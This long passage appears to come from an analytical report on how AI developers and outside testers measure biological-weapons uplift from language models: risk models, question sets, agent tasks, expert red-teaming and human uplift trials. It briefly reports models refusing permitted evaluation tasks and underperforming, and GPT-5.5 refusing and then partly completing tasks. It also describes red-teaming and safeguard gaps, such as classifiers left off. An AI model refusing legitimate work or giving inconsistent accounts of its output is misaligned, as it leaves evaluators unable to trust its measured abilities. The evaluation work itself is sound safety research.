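The result depends on numbers nobody knows. GovAI's calculation uses two analogies for how many people would attempt an attack, and they differ by a factor of ten. Switching from one to the other throughout the calculation also changes expected deaths by a factor of ten, which is more than the sevenfold effect of AI. Someone could therefore accept every claim about what AI can do and still reach a very different estimate by changing the assumed number of attackers.

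The sevenfold increase depends partly on Righetti's guess that people without specialist training become twice as willing to try once they know AI can help them. Without that assumption, and with his other central values unchanged, the increase is only a little over fourfold. The published 90% ranges for the yearly risk, 0.02% to 1.4% before AI and 0.15% to 13% after, overlap a lot.

The analysts Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models to estimate the likelihood of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. The events are too rare for anyone to settle the dispute by checking the forecasts against outcomes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers lack reliable risk estimates and therefore rely on experiments that measure how much AI helps people. These experiments do produce data, but they cover only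 part of the formula.

It is also unclear how a model's score translates into the chance that an attack succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common thresholds from risk estimates. For cyberattacks, it cites evidence that the chance of success rises fairly steadily with a model's capability. For biology, it finds the help from AI "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", and no single test that can serve as a proxy for the risk. Anthropic says in its February Risk Report that it, too, finds it hard to translate strong test results into how much a model would help a real attacker over months, and it describes the likelihood in words. For its statement that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, it cites only GovAI's paper, which provides one set of rough numbers.

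An estimate can also be wrong because of something nobody listed as an input. Anthropic's February conclusion about known weapons assumed that its classifiers were protecting its strongest models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. This does not mean that any of them did harm, but estimating the probability of terrorism more carefully would not have revealed the missing protection.

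Righetti replies that a rough model still shows where the uncertainty comes from. In his model, much of the uncertainty comes from two inputs: how many trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic, and how bad the worst epidemics would be. An AI company cannot learn either by testing its AI models. Governments may have private information about how many biologists would want to cause an epidemic, so a government could probably improve the estimate more by examining its own files than by commissioning another test of chatbots' biology knowledge.

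The comparison between the two cases is also more reliable than either total. If there are only a tenth as many willing attackers as Righetti thinks, the risks with and without AI both fall by a factor of ten, and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. The extra deaths would fall to 1,200 a year, valued at about $10 billion, which would still justify spending a lot on safeguards. An estimate only needs to be accurate enough for the decision at hand, and deciding whether to block a certain kind of question requires much less accuracy than deciding whether to stop building the models.

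This reply works for choosing between safeguards and deciding what to study next. It works less well when a company or regulator wants to declare a risk acceptable, because then the total matters, and nobody knows the total to within a factor of ten. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards and thinks the numbers do not justify an overreaction. That is reasonable for his scenario, but he covers only lone attackers, not states or well-resourced groups, so his total is closer to a minimum for biological risk as a whole.

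### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose everyone agreed on the numbers. Developers could still reach opposite verdicts, depending on whose risk they count.

Marginal risk is the danger that one developer's models add to the danger from everyone else's. Absolute risk is the danger that the industry as a whole creates. Suppose five companies have equally helpful models, any one of which is enough to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, as in GovAI's example. Each company's marginal risk is zero, because if it withdrew its model, an attacker could use one of the others. Together the five companies have added 12,000 expected deaths a year, but judging each by its marginal risk would hold none of them responsible.

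Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why it stopped. If one careful company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, those others set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

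The argument is sound but limited, and all five companies could make it. A developer that considers only marginal risk has a reason to let another company release a dangerous capability first. The first release adds a great deal of risk, and the next company can then cite it to argue that its own release adds little.

A company can partly address this problem by reporting both its own contribution to the risk and the risk from the industry as a whole, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a way for the company to signal when the industry-wide risk is too high, even if its own contribution is small. Mowshowitz likes that the August report covers both. In February, the choice between the two made no difference for known weapons because Anthropic gave the same verdict on both.

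However, Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk there would be if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. This is useful for testing whether Anthropic's conduct would be safe if every developer acted the same way, but it does not estimate the danger the world actually faces, which also depends on the developers with the weakest safeguards. A careful company could do well on both measures even if the total risk was alarming.

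Some developers build the marginal comparison into the experiment. Before releasing Beam, its developer ran a trial to test whether the model gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, a model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes only that neither model gave novices material help, because the trial was small and had one large outlier. The report treats the trial as one input to its assessment of marginal risk.

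If Kimi K3 had helped novices a lot, Beam could have helped them just as much and still added little marginal risk. The next developer could then use Beam as its baseline and release a model that helped slightly more, and later developers could do the same. Each release would seem to add little risk compared with the previous one, while the absolute risk kept rising.

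## Tests of what models know and can do

An AI company can learn more about the chance that an attempt succeeds than about the other two terms in the formula for expected harm, because that chance depends partly on what the company's own models can do. The cheapest way to measure what a model can do is to give it questions and tasks and score the results. A company can repeat such tests for every new model without recruiting volunteers.

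### Question sets

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems and tacit knowledge, and some include images. The model has to pick every correct answer from a list. This strict format is probably one reason expert virologists average only 22.1%.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic said in February 2026 had high levels of biology knowledge, scored 48.3%, more than twice the experts' average. In April, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. By September, Anthropic had reported a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1.

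Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, the ranking of two of its models reversed. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but on the new one Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%.

SecureBio has built three more question sets, which it keeps private. GPT-5.5 did about as well on those:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5's score | Experts it outscored |
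|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | All |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | All |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | All |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | All but one, who answered two questions |

Experts often answer only some of the questions, so "all" means that GPT-5.5 did better than each expert on the part that expert took.

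Refusals make the scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest, which may have been easier. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the training to refuse harmful requests. This does not fully solve the problem, since the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed.

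LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more ordinary research skills, such as reading figures and understanding laboratory protocols, and compares models with human biologists. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes it among the biological tests, but the company's list for Mythos 5.1 does not. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, still lists an open-ended version of the protocol questions. A model that scores well on questions like these would be useful in a laboratory, but most people who want such help are doing legitimate research.

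### When models beat the experts

A low score on a test of a skill that a novice lacks and needs to make a weapon can give a model's developer good grounds for ruling out that the model could supply that skill. A high score does not show that the novice would succeed with the model's help, because the novice could still fail for many other reasons.

A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. It stops being useful for ruling out danger well before then. Mythos 5.1 still gets 42% of the virology questions wrong, so scores can rise much further, but models passed the expert average long ago. Higher scores since then show that models know more virology, but not how much more dangerous they are.

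Anthropic treats a virology score as notable once it reaches the expert average. Mythos 5.1 exceeded that mark and two other marks, set for longer tasks. Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

Writing harder questions keeps tests useful for a while longer. World Class Bio tried this with 96 questions that need written answers, but GPT-5.5 already outscores nearly everyone who has taken it. If the questions get much harder, hardly anyone may be able to provide a human baseline.

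A low score can also be uninformative. Another SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA that would pass suppliers' safety screening and still function. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten targets. But Anthropic thinks the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, so it plans to drop the test. This is the only one of Anthropic's three automated CB-1 tests that the model has not beaten.

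### Grading answers by hand

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that most existing tests check whether an answer is right rather than whether it gives any uplift. They also think existing tests pay too little attention to differences between attackers and to the non-biological parts of an attack.

Two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, developed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They selected its 1,010 open-ended prompts because ordinary search tools could not readily answer them. In a pilot, 15 specialists in biology, biodefence and covert operations graded 942 of one model's answers. Each specialist graded about 200 to 400, so each answer received roughly three to six ratings.

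The graders scored accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public. They also estimated how likely a user would be to accept the answer instead of trying again or looking elsewhere. This estimate is useful because a wrong but convincing answer could waste months of an attacker's time. The researchers removed a few answers before grading because the model had mistaken the name of a bacterium for that of a vegetable.

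Ackerman and colleagues call the method rapid, but having fifteen specialists each read hundreds of answers is a lot of work to repeat for every release. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so graders can judge whether an answer is accurate and dangerous, but not whether a competent biologist would have done better.

### Tasks for agents

A real project involves many connected steps, and a model that answers separate questions well might still fail partway through. Developers therefore also test AI agents on longer tasks.

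Anthropic tests models on two long virology tasks developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, but it chose that threshold itself, so the scores do not show how the model compares with a person.

A task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has a much better human baseline. Since 2018, Dyno has given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology. They get two to three hours to find patterns in unfamiliar biological data, make predictions and propose new designs. Dyno scores the predictions with a Spearman correlation, which compares the participant's ranking with the true one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

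Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one attempt beat the best participant. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market. That conclusion is a little too strong if each person had only one attempt, because the best of eight attempts is usually well above a typical one. However, a typical attempt still beat most specialists.

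The score may understate what the model can do. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources in dollar terms. On the review's own prices, the gap could be larger, up to about 15 times. Two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750, while the model's allowance of a million tokens (the units of text that models process) costs about $50. This comparison does not show how much better the model would do with more money, but another of Anthropic's results suggests that it would improve. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had a longer time limit, twice as many tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts by another model.

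SecureBio's agent tests gave less clear results for GPT-5.5. On three tasks that combine biology and programming, the model beat the median human expert but made some simple mistakes, such as submitting badly indented code. On nine tasks that require specialised biological AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. In some runs the model refused but then completed part of the task anyway, so neither its refusal rate nor its score is reliable.

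*SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of SecureBio's work in 2025, reports that agents could operate protein-design tools effectively but were inconsistent across a whole workflow. Newer models are probably better at this, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capabilities.

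OpenAI has begun testing for abilities closer to original research. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for its "High" biological threshold from those for the more severe "Critical" one. Some of the new tests are only exploratory, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In one of these, Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. But with only 21 results, someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get at least 14 right nearly one time in ten.

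Another OpenAI test, EUREKA-Bench, measures how well models develop new methods in computational biology, with separate scores for accuracy and novelty. Separate scores are useful for assessing help with novel weapons, since a model could score well on accuracy by applying a well-known method.

### Harmless stand-ins

Many of these tests replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. In a simulated laboratory test that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra works with three benign organisms. In a second Dyno task, the model must predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy would still assemble properly.

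Dyno scores this second task by how often a model gives a working variant a higher probability than one that doesn't work. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. By reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 beat the baseline, an existing AI model for proteins used without adjustment. Nobody has measured how well human experts do. Anthropic calls the task the simplest version of a much more complex prediction problem and a "necessary but insufficient" indicator.

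One reason to use stand-ins is that a realistic test with an answer key would itself be dangerous if it leaked. Models are also less likely to refuse a harmless task, and a company can invite more outside specialists to take part.

The drawback of a stand-in is that a model may know much more or much less about it than about the real thing. Ackerman and colleagues point out that less practical information is public for tightly controlled pathogens, but there can be a lot of historical material on their use as weapons. Models trained on public text may reflect both patterns. Testing with a stand-in could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

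Their benchmark names real pathogens for this reason. They argue that this is less hazardous than it sounds because the dataset contains no answers. But the model being tested still produces answers, and someone has to keep those answers secure.

### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teaming covers some of what fixed tests miss, because a specialist can follow up on a vague answer or notice an unexpected mistake. Anthropic asks its experts to rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model provides nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it provides insights that few experts could.

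Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two of the three chemists gave it a 3, which means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, so their average was also 2. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

The comments are more informative than the scores. Mythos 5.1 was good at summarising literature and at high-level planning, but its plans were over-optimistic, and it presented guesses as figures and made errors of scale of up to a factor of ten. It readily revised a plan when experts challenged it, but users who did not know what to challenge tended to carry the errors forward. The model could therefore be a decent assistant to experts but a bad guide for novices, who need more help.

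SecureBio had three of its biologists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spend about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that had not been published. This match is hard to explain as recall of published work, but it is a single example. Frequent refusals also kept two of the biologists from finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own fields.

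In a more structured exercise, Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using AI. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The pairs with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. The model seems to have made up for much of the missing expertise, though five pairs are too few to estimate how much.

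*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise of this kind. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted plans without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But they gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

In 27 of 32 responses across two scenarios, participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Testing that opinion would take an uplift trial. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he is not convinced that this method would reveal in advance when a model had made a real leap. Each new model looks modestly better than the last, and someone may eventually find a way around the remaining weaknesses.

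### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, criticised company evaluations of biological risk in 2025. It observed that models were quickly approaching the maximum scores on most of the publicly described tests, and that these tests left out much of the difficulty of a real project. It also said that companies disclosed too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge how strong the evidence was.

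Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. The details could help an attacker, and publishing the questions could spoil the test because later models might train on the answers. Anthropic says it has high confidence that its models are solving a new problem because Dyno's data is kept unpublished. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested because it refused so few requests that publicising its performance might have directed people to it.

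These reasons justify keeping a test's content secret, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out how many experts took part, how long they worked or how widely they disagreed. The review of Mythos 5.1 says Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons probably rested on fewer than ten experts. It agrees with the verdict but calls for more experts, new automated tests and an outside assessor with access to the unpublished evidence. It found no sign that any third party had checked the chemical and biological findings.

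Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named Frontier Design and the evaluation organisation METR among the outside groups that had tested the new model before release. This partly answers the criticism, though testing a model is different from auditing the company's reasoning about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests.

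SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good argument for outside testing. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI fixed the problem before release with an updated version that refused them all. Every version with the full safeguards had refused every request, so the problem was limited to a second layer of protection, the model's own refusals.

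Outside testers can have little time with a model and financial ties to the company that made it. SecureBio had only a week with GPT-5.5, and it delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. It also licenses its tests to several of the companies whose models it assesses, which makes the work possible but gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with them.

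SecureBio also wants testing to continue after release. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%, a change that a system card published at launch would not show.

None of these proposals would settle what a test score implies about the chance of an attack. Mueller and Donoughe made that question a priority for SecureBio in 2026.

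## Trials of how much people gain

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so if the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the reason.

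The result depends a lot on what the control group can use. Anthropic's 2025 tests compared participants' success with what people could do using the tools of 2023, before AI-written answers became a normal part of web searches. Reflection's trial of its model Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, had no internet-only group. Each participant had five hours and could use only the model they were given, either Beam or Kimi K3. The trial can therefore show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, but it is a poor measure of how much either adds to a web search.

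In most trials, participants write a plan. These are quick to collect, but specialists have to guess whether the plans would work. In a few trials, participants do a harmless stand-in task in a laboratory, which gives much better evidence but takes months.

### The trials of 2024

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) reports one of the first trials. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

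With fifteen teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the models were also weak by later standards, since they dated from the summer of 2023.

OpenAI's January 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, had 100 participants. Half had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave some of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest served as controls with only the internet. (Gupta and colleagues class OpenAI's early evaluations as lacking control groups, which is wrong for this study.) On a ten-point scale for accuracy, answers given with GPT-4 scored an average of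 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

OpenAI's results fit the idea that a flawed model helps experts more than novices, but the difference could easily be noise. Researchers have added very little evidence since. The later exercises with specialists, such as Frontier Design Group's, mostly had no comparison group working without the model, so they don't show how much the AI improved the experts' work. This gap matters because Anthropic's assessments now focus on help for experts.

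### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers that July and credited them with no other trial of this kind.

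On average, the control group scored 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. The uplift, or ratio to the control group's score, was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan had critical failures, though Anthropic says those written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer.

Anthropic used two thresholds, 2.8 and 5, from the first version of its system card, though some accounts give only one or the other. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anything in between would be unclear. In practice the lower threshold mattered more, because Anthropic wanted to know whether it could rule the danger out. Opus 4's uplift was just below 2.8.

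The Opus 4 group came very close to the lower limit of 2.8. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 means a score of 70%, only seven points above the group's score. The upper limit of 5 makes less sense. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic does not state the highest possible score. If the maximum is 100%, no model could have shown an uplift above 4, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative test for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since that would require a score of 105%.

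Anthropic also does not define the ±. It could be the spread of individual scores (a standard deviation), a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error of the average. The table shows the 95% range for the uplift under each reading, using a standard approximation for the error in a ratio and assuming nine people in each group.

| If ±13% is | The uplift could plausibly be |
|---|---|
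| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| A 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| The standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.5 |

Every range has 2.8 well inside it, so the missing definition matters little for the decision. Under any definition, Anthropic could not tell from a trial this small which side of its own limit the model was on. The ranges also account only for chance in who took part, not for whether Deloitte's rubric rewards the things that would matter in a real project. The rubric is not public, and Deloitte had updated it since the previous round.

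Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are much weaker evidence than real work, but says it used similar limits to be conservative. It concluded that it could not rule out the danger, which seems the only reasonable reading of these numbers, and strengthened its safeguards.

*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview model, describes a newer trial in virology. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of Mythos Preview, a ratio of about 2.5, as in the Opus 4 trial. The two trials set different tasks, so the similar ratios don't imply a lack of progress since Opus 4. The fall in critical failures is more worrying, since one such failure could stop a project.

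### Larger trials without a laboratory

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a much bigger planning trial. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, who had a little relevant education but no degree in the field. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with 120 to 140 people on each.

The trial had three groups. One planned with internet search alone, one had the model from the start, and one planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Specialists graded each plan four to six times without knowing which plans had involved the model.

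The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this definition, and the biological scenario showed the least uplift of the four. Amazon then added protections before wider release, and in a repeat of the test, the model was below the threshold.

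The radiological result is surprising, given how many developers concentrate on biology. The biological result is reassuring, but it comes from a strict definition that would not count someone who gets a lot of help improving a plan but none starting one, though that person is still more dangerous than before. The chemical scenario came close to this, where revised plans showed some operational gains but no scientific ones.

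Graders also rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, but neither scenario met the definition of material uplift. People can apparently receive expert-level instructions from a model without producing much better plans.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on tasks with definite answers. The team, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices questions and computing problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

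AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. The gain is still big, and on three of the four test sets with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

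The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices. Some participants also found a few of the questions online. AI produced no gain on only one task set, where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. The AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Much of AI's benefit on the other task sets may therefore have come from helping participants find the right source.

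The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices were second-guessing answers they didn't know enough to judge. Trusting the model more would have raised their scores on these tests, but in a real project it would also lead them to follow the model's mistakes.

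### Novices in a real laboratory

According to METR (2026), it was still unclear in 2025 whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. The few hands-on studies until then had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, but everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, which left little room for AI to help.

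*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial so far. The research group Active Site ran it in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Righetti, who wrote GovAI's risk estimate, was one of the senior authors.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related science. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on five tasks that together represented a complex procedure. Three tasks formed the core sequence. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, so participants had to work out which methods and supplies to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

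Seventy-seven people were randomly assigned to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The internet group could search, read forums and watch videos, but the organisers blocked AI tools, email and chat. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before the work began.

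Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Mid-2025 AI therefore made no detectable difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

With only nine successes in total, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. In percentage points, the interval runs from a fall of about ten to a rise of about seven. The results are therefore compatible with a doubling of the success rate, but they exclude a rise of ten percentage points, the size of the increase in GovAI's hypothetical warning, at least for these models under these conditions.

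The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need around 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

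Measures other than final success give a somewhat different picture. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was on one of the core tasks, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The gap in success rates on the task was just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but that is one favourable result among several comparisons.

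Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that completion rates were low. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts the steps differently, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17. It likewise calls the trend positive but not statistically significant.

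AI most likely gave participants a modest benefit, helping them start sooner and get further but rarely helping them finish. An attacker would have to finish, but might also work for longer than eight weeks, and the extra progress would then be of some use.

Some things were easier for participants than they would be for an attacker. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. Other things were harder. Participants could use AI and do research only during sessions, and they were presumably less motivated than an attacker, because they were working for an hourly wage and a completion bonus.

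The UK AI Security Institute has described more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, and it tested feasibility in a real laboratory. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The first result is about writing instructions, so it fits with Hong and colleagues' finding that novices get further on paper than at the bench. The second is harder to weigh without knowing how many novices would have succeeded on their own, since five people in Active Site's internet group also managed the core tasks.

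### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots could make someone capable of bioterrorism often point to tacit knowledge, especially the physical kind, which Ho and Berg call "somatic". If a lack of somatic knowledge is the main obstacle, question sets and planning trials are poor measures of the risk, because neither involves hands-on work.

Ho and Berg think this argument has some force but that its supporters probably overstate it. Expert virologists consider hands-on skill important but don't rank it above the other obstacles. Much tacit knowledge also isn't physical, and a model might supply that part. Brent and McKelvey go further and think the whole barrier is lower than most assessments assume.

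Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. Sceptics can point out that 95% of the people with AI failed, even though they had a laboratory, supplies and eight weeks. The AI group and the internet group both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn this work by watching someone do it. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

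However, the participants did well at the task that was supposed to depend most on hands-on technique. More than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher or AI, far more than the researchers had expected. Anthropic's pilot had suggested the same.

One of the tasks that most people failed required specialised analysis and the right choice of materials. The models often got these wrong, and a novice could not tell that the advice was bad. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct no more often.

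If participants failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a form of tacit knowledge, better models would not help much until they could watch and correct people as they worked. Better models would, however, remove the obstacle if it was bad advice, and models have improved a lot at specialised biology since the summer of 2025. The trial cannot fully separate the two explanations, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to finish some before starting others. But the bad advice is well documented, so it would be unwise to count on the need for tacit knowledge to keep the success rate at 5%.

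Novices may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But on the task where the researchers checked, people who used AI more did not do better, so telling people to use it more would probably not have changed the result.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their participants worked only on computers, so the study cannot show this for physical skills, but it does show that the on-screen part of the work is no longer much of a barrier. Sceptics also argue that attackers need equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. None of these trials tests that argument, because the laboratory trial supplied everything and the planning trials did not go beyond producing a plan.

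After Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the outcome of the laboratory trial and one another's estimates, the forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved into a noticeably narrower range. Some of the narrowing may have come from forecasters moving towards the group's view, which would have happened whatever the trial had found.

### Why the results arrive late

The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks of the trial left and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so they hardly had time to use either. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. As of December 2026, the newest model in the trial is more than fifteen months old.

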